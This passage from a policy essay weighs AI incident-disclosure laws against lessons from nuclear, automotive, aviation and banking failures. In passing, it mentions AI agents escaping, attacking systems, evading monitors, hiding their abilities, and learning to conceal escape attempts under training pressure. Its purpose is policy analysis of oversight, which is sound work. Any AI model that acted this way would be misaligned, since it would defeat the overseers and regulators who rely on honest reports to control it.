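Publishers can put an unusual string of characters in a document so that developers can find it and leave it out of their training data. This depends on every developer checking for the string, and it doesn't stop an agent from finding the page on its own. A better precaution is for investigators to describe fully what the agents did but keep exactly how the monitors work confidential. Other developers need to know what the agents did so they can search their own records, as Anthropic did after the July attack,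 but they often don't need the details of the monitors.

### False reassurance

A disclosure law could create the false sense of security that Governor Newsom feared from SB 1047, if people take silence as good news.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain developer had a serious loss of control last year, and the developer has reported nothing. If the law would have produced a report in 90% of such cases, the official should lower the estimate to about 2%. If it would have produced one in only 10% of cases, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. An official who assumes the 90% rate when the true rate is 10% will therefore feel much safer than the evidence justifies.

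Officials could easily have read too much into a lack of reports in 2026. California's emergency office held that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, so officials could learn very little from the absence of a mandatory report. In July, KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. By late September, Google and Meta had each confirmed a breach of their own.

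Mandatory reporting could also reduce the number of reported escapes without making models safer. A company that must report every escape has a strong reason to train its models to stop escaping, but the training might only teach them to hide their attempts. The reporting duty would then make a takeover slightly more likely while making officials less worried about one.

Newsom's objection applies to any law with gaps, including SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. A disclosure law may mislead people less than a licence would, because a licensed model seems to have the government's approval. Silence also does harm only if it reassures someone who would otherwise have acted, and the disclosures of 2026 left most officials more worried than before. The state could reduce the remaining risk by listing, in its yearly summary, the publicly known incidents that developers did not have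 to report.

### Paperwork, cost and trade secrets

Safety staff who write reports have less time for other safety work. Suppose a company has 100 people working on safety, or 1,200 months of work a year. If it publishes four transparency reports at 20 months each, files four internal-use summaries at five months each, and spends another 20 months on its framework and incident reports, the total is 120 months, a tenth of the staff's time. At $50,000 a month, this costs $6 million, which is about 1.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and a trivial share for the biggest, but the staff are very hard to replace.

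Staff would spend some of that time anyway, because they have to assess a model's risks whether or not anybody reads the result. Belfield argues that companies already hold nearly all the information they would share before training, and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of what the training run does. Companies would save more time by using one set of documents for every state, which should be possible because New York copied California's list of topics. The time staff spend on disclosure is still worth watching in a fast race, when a month of a good researcher's work might matter most.

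The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, puts the cost of regulation much higher. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little idea of what filing reports costs a few very large developers.

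The association's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about consistency. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, he said that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His examples included laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. The frontier laws have mostly avoided this problem so far because they share thresholds and exempt small companies from most duties. The problem could get worse if each state revises its definition of an incident separately.

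Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Belfield lists training dates, computing power and datasets among the details companies may want to hide, because rivals could use them to work out costs and release plans. A rival could also try to beat a published date, so the commercial harm partly overlaps with the harm in the race model.

Confidential reports to the government answer most of this objection. They also avoid the competition-law problem that could arise if a few companies exchanged such information privately. But a company can call something a trade secret only because it is embarrassing. Belfield notes the allegation that companies keep their training data secret partly to hide copyrighted material. Officials therefore need to see the full reports even when the public does not.

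### Compelled speech and weak federal rules

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and companies can use it to challenge disclosure laws. States have the most freedom when they require businesses to disclose plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require lawyers who advertised that losing clients would owe no fees to mention that those clients might still owe litigation costs. Such a rule needs only a reasonable link to preventing deception, as long as the information is factual and uncontroversial and the duty isn't too burdensome.

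Opinions are harder to compel. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two of the state's disclosure requirements. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The law kept these assessments confidential, but the court still found that requiring them probably violated the First Amendment.

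The date of an AI incident is a fact, but a company's view of whether its model could kill more than 50 people is closer to an opinion, and the subject is controversial. California could reply that, unlike both of those laws, SB 53 doesn't ask companies to judge other people's speech, and that it resembles the long-standing duty of factories to report hazards. This reply seems strong for incident reports but less certain for summaries of catastrophic risk.

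A lawsuit can weaken a law even if no court rules on the case. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. Broadband Breakfast reports that the state rewrote the law before any ruling. The privacy group EPIC said the new version, which relies mainly on notices, dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

A successful constitutional challenge could do even more damage to a federal law. As introduced, the FRONTIER bill does not make its override of state rules depend on its own disclosure duties. If a court struck down the duties but left the override in place, developers might have no enforceable duty to disclose under federal or state law.

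Even without a lawsuit, a weak federal disclosure law could leave people worse informed than no federal law at all. FRONTIER as introduced would probably also block some of what California proposed in November, such as a 48-hour reporting deadline, and its override has no time limit. At the December debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who wrote a bill similar to SB 53, criticised a proposed three-year override. According to Keith, he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

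The override, not the disclosure, would cause this harm, and Congress could pass one without the other. But legislators bargain over them together, and a company that faces strict state rules may accept mild federal reporting to get rid of them. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Representative Trahan's proposed floor would instead leave state protections in force.

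### What confidential or delayed disclosure changes

Disclosure can make some scenarios worse. In the two-team example, moving from private to public knowledge of capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%, or 25 extra disasters for every 100 that would otherwise happen. The earlier estimate for multipolar failure, using the lower guess of 50% for whether developers look and report, was that a warning prevents between one and two catastrophes in every 100. A law would therefore do net harm in that scenario if it moved companies even a tenth of the way towards full knowledge of one another. With five teams, full knowledge would add fewer than one disaster per 100, so the law would do slightly more good than harm. These figures combine a simple model with invented probabilities, but they show that a small harm could cancel a small benefit.

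The regret reading is easier to defend if the law separates kinds of information. Companies can publish their safety practices and the basic facts of incidents, and give officials confidential information about the capabilities of unreleased models, security details and commercial plans. That would avoid most of the race effect and the trade-secret problem. But the public would put less pressure on companies, and the arrangement would depend on officials who now have few powers and few experts.

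Confidentiality also prevents rivals from checking on one another, which they must do to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside each company could shorten the time that progress stays hidden. The evaluators could report only whether a company had kept to an agreed pace, without publishing its test scores or methods. Rivals would learn something about the company's capabilities from this, but much less than from a full report.

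Delayed publication is a compromise between secrecy and openness. If officials hear at once and the public hears two months later, engineers have time to fix flaws and companies keep most of their commercial advantage. The delay does almost no harm under gradual disempowerment. Under a fast takeover, the public never gets the warning, although it could do little in a week anyway.

The existing state laws are fairly close to this design. Their secrecy makes them less useful for warning the public, but it also means they do little to speed up a race.

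## What disclosure achieved before industrial accidents

Confidential reports protect trade secrets and do little to speed up a race, but they can prevent accidents only if somebody reads them and warns the right people. Nuclear power, car manufacturing and aviation have relied on such reports for decades. After their worst accidents, investigators traced in detail what had happened to the earlier warnings.

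### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, equipment failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators believed it had closed. A gauge suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was soon no longer under water. Little radiation escaped, but the accident cost at least $1 billion.

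President Carter's inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, concluded in its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (October 1979) that the core would have survived if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made much the same mistake. A valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators interfered with the cooling. This did not lead to a serious accident because the reactor was running at only 9% power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

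Plants had to report such events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and both the NRC and the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated this one. More than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs power plants, raised similar concerns. None of these warnings reached the plant's operators. Valves of this type had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers.

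The NRC published an account of Davis-Besse under the heading "valve malfunction" but did not mention that the operators had interrupted the cooling. Readers could learn from it that valves can stick, but not that the operators' natural response was dangerous. One NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest his colleagues in what the operators had done, then went directly to two of the agency's commissioners a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

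The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC collected plenty of information but had no systematic way to search it for danger signs. It relied on individual employees to remember past events. Two months before the accident, Congress's audit office, the GAO, had made a similar criticism in *Reporting Unscheduled Events at Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (1979). It noted that after the NRC discovered a safety problem at two plants, a review of old reports showed that the problem had been widespread for some time.

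OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they treated the agents' message board as a technical fault. Following the engineer's memo, officials could also ask of any AI incident what the same behaviour would have done at full power. For a model, full power could mean greater ability, more copies or access to more important computers. An agent that fails to break out of a test might do more harm under those conditions, as the reactor running at 9% power might have at full power.

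The NRC learned from the accident and began to publish reports on "precursors", events that could have led to severe core damage, based on a systematic review of plants' filings. In 2005 it set up a programme to assess operating experience and pass on the lessons. Two decades later, NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* found that the agency used this information effectively when inspecting emergency diesel generators. This is good evidence that the NRC got better at reading what plants report, though it covers only one type of equipment.

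### General Motors' ignition switches

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles failed in crashes that killed more than 200 people. Rules under the Act require carmakers to send early-warning data to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) every quarter. The data include every claim of death or injury, certain field reports about particular faults, and totals for complaints, warranty claims and property damage.

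The system missed a fault in General Motors' cars for more than a decade. If the driver's knee knocked the keys, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, shutting off the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The transport department's inspector general examined the failure in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). Between 2003 and 2013, GM filed about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the vehicles it later recalled. The public also sent NHTSA 9,266 complaints about them.

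Most of these papers didn't identify the switch, but a few described the fault exactly. In March 2005 a GM employee reported that a car had stalled on a highway when the employee's knee hit the key holder. GM filed the report under "Engine and Engine Cooling". It filed a similar report in 2007 under "Electrical" and a service bulletin about the problem under "Steering". The rules provided 24 codes for vehicles with perhaps 15,000 parts, and NHTSA let companies choose the code.

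In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash linked the air bags' failure to open to the ignition switch, which appeared to have been in the "accessory" position. A search of NHTSA's website had turned up five complaints about switches turning off in the same model. GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report that June. Two employees reviewed it, but neither recorded the link between the switch and the air bags.

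That November, an NHTSA panel considered a proposal to investigate air bags that had failed to open in 29 crashes, in which four people died. The panel declined and left no written reason. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had misunderstood how the air bags worked. A senior official had wanted to "jump on" the problem, and the agency assigned an employee to monitor it. The employee left in 2008, and nobody took over the monitoring.

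NHTSA also had too few people for the volume of reports. By 2014 one employee was screening about 330 public complaints a day in roughly half his working time, or about 44 seconds each if he spent four hours on them. The staff who interpreted statistical tests on the companies' data had no training in statistics, and the agency had never worked out what results to expect for cars without defects. From 2012 GM submitted most documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software couldn't read. Staff read only one of 13 reports that may have concerned the switch, and they didn't notice the format problem until after the recall.

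The data had gaps too. NHTSA had the power to inspect carmakers' records but told DOT OIG that it had never used it and relied on an "honor system". Another manufacturer had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff said that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that it had concealed the switch defect from the regulator, and it paid $900 million. The case therefore can't show that full disclosure fails, but even the incomplete data contained enough to find the fault seven years before the recall of February 2014. The defect caused at least 124 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015).

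### Between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied and quantified the danger of the Boeing 737 MAX, so a lack of readers can't explain what happened. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and key FAA staff did not know that the company had made it much more powerful during development.

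The same aircraft had nearly the same emergency the day before. That crew regained control by switching off the electric motor that adjusts the tail. But their written report mentioned neither this nor the stall warning that had continued through most of the flight, and the next crew took off without knowing about either. California's "short and plain statement" of an AI incident could easily omit details that matter as much.

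On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such an emergency. An internal FAA analysis of 3 December estimated that, without a software change, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA kept the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on the change. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and many other countries did so before the United States followed on 13 March.

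Rough arithmetic suggests why waiting could have seemed tolerable. Fifteen crashes over 30 to 45 years is one every two or three years, but that is for a fleet of several thousand aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying by March 2019, less than a tenth of what Boeing expected to sell. At the same risk per aircraft, a fleet that size would have less than one crash every 20 years, or about a 1% chance of one in 97 days. The analysis assumed, however, that pilots would nearly always respond correctly. Officials should have doubted this, because the small fleet had already lost an aircraft within 17 months of entering service.

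The public learned of the analysis only in December 2019, when a US House committee released it. Foreign regulators had grounded the aircraft before the FAA did in March, so some of them might have acted on the forecast if they had seen it a year earlier. When only one agency sees a report, everyone depends on that agency to act.

### Aviation's confidential reporting system

The case most favourable to disclosure also comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to approach the airport allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

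The FAA started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls this system the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that doesn't regulate.

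Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, read the reports and may call the sender with questions. They remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter that describes incidents other crews can learn from.

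The immunity rule gives people a reason to take part. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and the FAA finds out from radar records. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if all these conditions hold:

- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
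- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

NASA sends the pilot a dated slip as proof of filing. The FAA can't use the report itself as evidence for a penalty unless it concerns an accident or a crime, which NASA passes on to the authorities. The rule therefore protects people who promptly report honest mistakes, but not people who fly dangerously on purpose.

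A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It can subpoena records and witnesses, enter crash sites and test wreckage, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. Manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations, partly because they want the information. People suing for damages can't use the board's reports as evidence, which makes cooperating less risky. The Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, though it can refuse them.

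In aviation, NASA gathers lessons, the NTSB finds causes and the FAA punishes violations. Wei and Heim compared nine safety-critical industries and found that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because fear of punishment keeps people from reporting. They also point out that a regulator may not want reports that make it look bad.

The evidence that people use such systems is strong. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reach the FAA's own reporting systems. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of that database and added details to another 7%, so it helps to collect reports from more than one group. But a collision with wildlife is harder to overlook than a model that hides its abilities, and reporting a collision seldom embarrasses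 anybody.

The evidence that reports prevent crashes is weaker. From February 2009 to January 2025, no accident to a US airliner killed more than one passenger, but engines, simulators and navigation also improved after 1976. After the TWA crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Those devices would have reduced such crashes even without reports to NASA.

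The system also does not always lead to action. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, a captain told NASA that the aircraft's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there 15,214 times since October 2021, and extremely close in 85 of those cases. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

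| Case | What had to be reported | Was the sign in the reports? | Who read it? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Unusual events at nuclear plants | Yes, 18 months before | The manufacturer and the NRC | Investigated, but didn't warn operators |
| GM ignition switch | Deaths, injuries and field reports, every quarter | Yes, often under the wrong code | NHTSA staff with little training | Declined to investigate in 2007 |
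| Boeing 737 MAX | Design changes before approval, accidents afterwards | Only partly before the first crash, clearly after it | FAA specialists | Warned pilots but kept the aircraft flying |
| Aviation's confidential system | Nothing, but prompt reports avoid penalties | Often, from the people involved | NASA's analysts | Alerted those who could fix the hazard |

### Accidents that never happened

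We can't estimate from these cases how often disclosure works, because three of them are famous only for ending badly. When a plant rewrites its instructions in response to a report and no accident follows, there is no presidential commission to investigate what happened.

Suppose companies in one country report 100 dangerous faults and officials fix 80 of them in time. The other 20 cause accidents, and investigators find an ignored warning behind every one. In a second country, officials fix only 10 of 100 reported faults, and investigators find an ignored warning behind each of the 90 accidents that follow. Officials in the first country prevent eight times as many accidents, but anyone who read only the accident reports would conclude that disclosure had failed completely in both.

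Supporters of disclosure can overstate its benefit by counting every repair as an averted disaster, when some of the 80 faults might never have hurt anyone. NHTSA says that it has influenced the recall of almost 9 million vehicles a year, on average, since 2000. That is some evidence of success, but nobody knows how many crashes those recalls prevented. Drivers may also deserve much of the credit, since the agency relies mainly on their complaints. About 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, but DOT OIG found that officials preferred cases likely to end in a recall and that screeners stopped proposing the others.

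A fairer test would choose its cases before anyone knew how they ended. The NRC's precursor work comes close. For each reported event, analysts estimate the chance that further equipment failures or human mistakes would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. This gives near misses a score that doesn't depend on luck, and lets analysts see whether dangerous events are becoming rarer. A state office could try the same with AI incidents by asking experts how likely each one was to become a catastrophe. Their estimates would be much rougher, because engineers know how a reactor fails but have no comparable account of how a model would take over.

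The selection problem also limits what these cases imply for the invented probabilities. In three of the four, somebody in authority received a clear warning and didn't do enough, but that isn't evidence that officials act on only one warning in four. The accidents are still useful for finding weak points, because the same kinds of failure recur in industries that have little else in common.

### What carries over to AI

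The favourable case differs from the others mainly in what happens after a report arrives. NASA's analysts know how to fly, are employed to look for hazards, and can reach the people who need a warning. Before 1979, the NRC gave nobody the job of looking for patterns. NHTSA assigned people to that job, but hired too few and trained them badly. Expert readers aren't enough, as the 737 MAX shows, but without them even 15,600 reports achieved very little.

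California already separates the office that receives reports from the official who enforces the law, as aviation does, though perhaps by accident. But the office may pass reports on, and developers get no immunity for reporting promptly. In New York, the office that receives reports can also penalise developers. Neither state has an investigator like the NTSB. Neither requires its office to send warnings to other developers, the step that failed before both Three Mile Island and TWA 514.

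Aviation's immunity rule would need changes before it could work for AI. It protects individuals who could lose their licences. AI engineers have no licence, and the company usually has the most to fear, because it faces lawsuits and bad publicity that no regulator can protect it from. The ten-day limit also works because a pilot generally knows straight away that something went wrong, whereas OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

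AI also changes much faster than the products in these cases. GM used the same switch for years, so reports about it accumulated. If an official needs six similar incidents to recognise a pattern, and a model causes one every two months, collecting enough takes a year. By then the developer may have replaced the model twice. Some patterns will carry over to new models because developers reuse training methods, but officials will be less sure that old reports apply.

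Unlike a faulty switch, a misaligned model may behave better when an inspector is watching. Machines are also easier to fix than models. Once the NRC understood the operators' mistake, it could tell every plant what to do, but a developer that learns why its model deceives people may still not know how to stop the deception.

These industries also learned partly from disasters that other people survived and could study. After two crashes, regulators could still ground the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing repaired it. A successful AI takeover might leave nobody able to stop and repair the AI, so developers and officials would have to learn everything from near misses. The comparison with these industries fits corrupted succession better, as long as investigators can still recover a trustworthy copy of the records.

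Air traffic controllers watch aircraft from every airline at once, so they can spot a near collision between two airlines' planes. Nobody has a similar view of AI agents from different developers, which leaves AI without this safeguard against multipolar failure. Gradual disempowerment has no equivalent of a crash, so an investigation would have no clear starting point.

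## What disclosure achieved before financial crises

American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish their finances since the 1930s. They file audited accounts every year and shorter reports every quarter, executives can go to prison for lying in them, and thousands of analysts read them for a living. AI disclosure laws are weaker in each of these respects. If professional readers missed the warnings in company accounts, officials could easily miss warnings in AI companies' reports.

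These cases have the same selection problem as the industrial accidents, so they are better evidence of how disclosure fails than of how often it fails. A warning can fail in five ways, which condense the first six premises. The rules may not cover the danger (coverage), the company may hide it (candour), readers may misunderstand the warning (interpretation), people may do too little about it (response), or it may come too late (timing).

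### Enron's footnotes

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. About a year earlier Jim Chanos, whose fund made money when share prices fell, had read its public filings and started betting against it. He explained his reasons to a congressional committee in February 2002. Enron booked the profits it expected from long contracts as soon as it signed them, which should have made it look very profitable. But it earned only about 7% on its capital before tax, and Chanos thought its cost of capital was closer to 9%. Executives were also selling their own shares, and the footnotes in the filings mentioned deals with partnerships that a senior Enron officer ran.

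In his essay *Open Secrets* (2007), Malcolm Gladwell argues that Enron's investors had too much information to make sense of, rather than too little. He points out that business students at Cornell found signs of manipulated earnings in the company's public accounts in 1998 and advised selling. Most investors had the same accounts, but most Wall Street analysts still recommended the shares in the autumn of 2001.

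Gladwell is only partly right, because the filings left out a lot. Chanos and his colleagues repeatedly read the footnotes about the partnerships and still couldn't tell how the partnerships affected Enron. Accounting rules let Enron keep such a partnership off its books if outsiders supplied as little as 3% of the capital, and some of its partnerships didn't meet even that requirement. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million.

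Chanos needed only a good reason to bet, and he could profit if he was right. But an official who wants to restrict an AI model needs something closer to proof, and gets no reward for noticing that a transparency report looks odd.

### False data about mortgages

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and sold investors the right to the repayments. The sellers described the loans in detail, including whether the borrower would live in the house and whether they had taken out a second loan against it. A second loan matters because it leaves the borrower with less of their own money at stake.

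Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, checked these descriptions by matching the sellers' records with a credit bureau's records of the same borrowers. If a seller reported no second loan and the bureau had one on file, the description was false. They found false information about borrowers' housing equity in 7–14% of loans, and those loans defaulted 70% more often than similar loans. The problem affected securities from every reputable seller. It probably arose late in the chain of sales, which suggests that much of it was not the borrowers' doing.

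This may explain little of the crisis, even though it looks like a plain failure of candour. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a response by three Federal Reserve economists to an early version of the study, cites a forecast that Lehman Brothers analysts published in August 2005. The analysts expected securities backed by subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit records) to lose about 17% if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. Prices fell twice as fast, and the losses came to about 23%. Investors therefore had a fair idea of what falling prices would do to them, but they didn't expect prices to fall.

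The economists also estimated how far the false data could have misled someone who believed all of it. Using the highest figures in the published study, defaults would exceed that person's forecast by a factor of

(0.86 × 1) + (0.14 × 1.7) ≈ 1.10

If false data had been the only source of error, an investor who expected 8% of the loans to default would have seen about 8.8% default. For subprime loans made in 2006, defaults exceeded expectations by about 40 percentage points, so false data can account for less than one point of the error.

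That calculation is about averages, though. Piskorski and colleagues found that investors who held securities containing misdescribed loans suffered severe losses. Investors who assume that sellers sometimes lie can still forecast average defaults fairly well, but can't tell which securities are worse than described. That uncertainty is tolerable for someone who owns hundreds of securities, but not for an official who oversees five AI companies, because the one false report may be about the dangerous model.

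### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed its reports on time until it failed on 15 September 2008. In 2010 Anton Valukas, an investigator appointed by the bankruptcy court, explained how Lehman had made its debts look smaller.

Banks often borrow cash for a few days by handing over securities and promising to buy them back, an arrangement called a repo. The debt normally stays on the balance sheet. Lehman used a version it called Repo 105, in which it handed over at least $105 in securities for every $100 in cash and used the larger margin to justify recording the deal as a sale. Just before a quarter ended, it used the cash to pay off other debts, so its reported assets and debts both shrank. A few days later it borrowed again to buy the securities back.

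At the end of May 2008, this removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet, so Lehman reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity instead of 13.9. Its filings did not mention the practice. In June, an employee, Matthew Lee, told the auditor, Ernst & Young, about the $50 billion, but the auditor did not tell the board's audit committee. Government supervisors were working inside Lehman by then, but according to Valukas they did not know about the practice either.

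Honest reporting might not have saved Lehman, which also had badly overvalued property and depended on lenders who could withdraw their funding overnight. But it would have given those lenders a reason to ask questions earlier.

Lehman could do this because its accounts showed its position on only one day each quarter. A quarterly summary of an AI model's internal use would have the same weakness if it gave only the number of agents running on the last day of the quarter. A company could pause its riskiest work for a weekend and truthfully report a lower number. Requiring the average and the highest number over the quarter would prevent this with very little extra work.

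### Silicon Valley Bank's published losses

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is the hardest case for supporters of disclosure, because it had published the most important numbers. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

Accounting rules let a bank value bonds at their original cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. The bank must disclose unrealised losses on these bonds but doesn't subtract them from the assets on its balance sheet, as the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* explains. At the end of 2022, SVB had $15 billion in unrealised losses and $16 billion in equity, according to a University of Pennsylvania (2024) case study. The losses exceeded a stricter measure of SVB's equity, which MUFG's *A Closer Look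 at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts at $11.8 billion. According to Fortune (2023), investors could read about losses on these bonds by 7 November 2022 at the latest, four months before the bank failed.

Some investors did react, and bets against SVB's shares had been rising since April 2022. But on 1 March 2023, nine days before the bank collapsed, only one of 24 analysts advised selling, and the credit rating agencies had not changed their ratings. SVB's auditor, KPMG, didn't raise the alarm either. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025) points out that KPMG certified the accounts of SVB and two other banks weeks or days before each collapsed. An audit mainly checks whether the figures are fair, so it does little to help when readers ignore correct figures.

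The danger at SVB was easier to miss than it now seems, because it came from a combination of bond losses and uninsured deposits. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) cites a study in which 10% of banks had larger unrealised losses than SVB and 10% had less capital. SVB was more unusual in that insurance did not cover 94% of its deposits, a share that only 1% of banks exceeded. A bank can survive losses on bonds if it can wait for them to mature, but SVB's depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. An AI model's hacking skill, internet access and habit of evading monitors could likewise each look ordinary, and a report that lists them separately might not alarm anyone.

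### What the supervisors knew

Officials knew more than investors did. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, Fed supervisors had 31 open findings against SVB when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Yet they rated the bank's liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when depositors want it) as satisfactory. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, they noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022.

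On 1 December 2022 the bank's supervisors warned senior officials in a memo that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that a forced sale of bonds could cause heavy losses. The supervisors also spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) by at least three years. When SVB crossed the new threshold in 2021, its new supervisory team inherited a "satisfactory" rating and hesitated to overturn it so soon. State AI laws have a similar threshold, at $500 million in revenue.

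SVB also changed how it measured its own risks. In April 2022 it projected a $35 billion cash shortfall in a 30-day crisis, according to PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can’t Be Handled at Meetings Speed*. The Federal Reserve found that managers later switched to milder assumptions in such tests. When the bank exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk, they changed the model that measured the risk. AI developers also set their own thresholds, so a change in how they measure a risk deserves as much attention as the result.

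After a year of warnings, SVB collapsed in two days, too quickly for any committee to respond. On 8 March it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that day. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

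### Why the supervisors waited

The Federal Reserve's staff wrote the 2023 review in under seven weeks and acknowledged in its *Preface* that they had the benefit of hindsight. They blamed the supervisors' slowness partly on a change of policy after 2018, which led supervisors to think they needed more evidence before acting.

An outside firm, Starling, reached a different conclusion in September 2026. It said supervisors knew of the main weaknesses, or should have known, by March 2022 (the Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*). It blamed confusion over who could decide and an old habit of avoiding risk, rather than the policy change. Some analysts have questioned the firm's independence (American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*), and its first findings mostly reassess three earlier government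 reviews (Campbell 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Both reviews found that officials had the information but used it too slowly.

Supervisors had also spent much of their effort on the wrong things. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in October 2026 that none of 54 findings since 2019 had addressed the bank's core financial risks (The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*). That seems to conflict with the 2023 review, which lists six findings on liquidity and one on interest-rate modelling. But Kupiec (2023) had told the Senate that nearly all the recommendations were about processes, such as how the bank tested itself, and that none described its funding as precarious. An AI office could make the same mistake by sending companies long lists of gaps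 in their paperwork without asking whether a model was safe to run.

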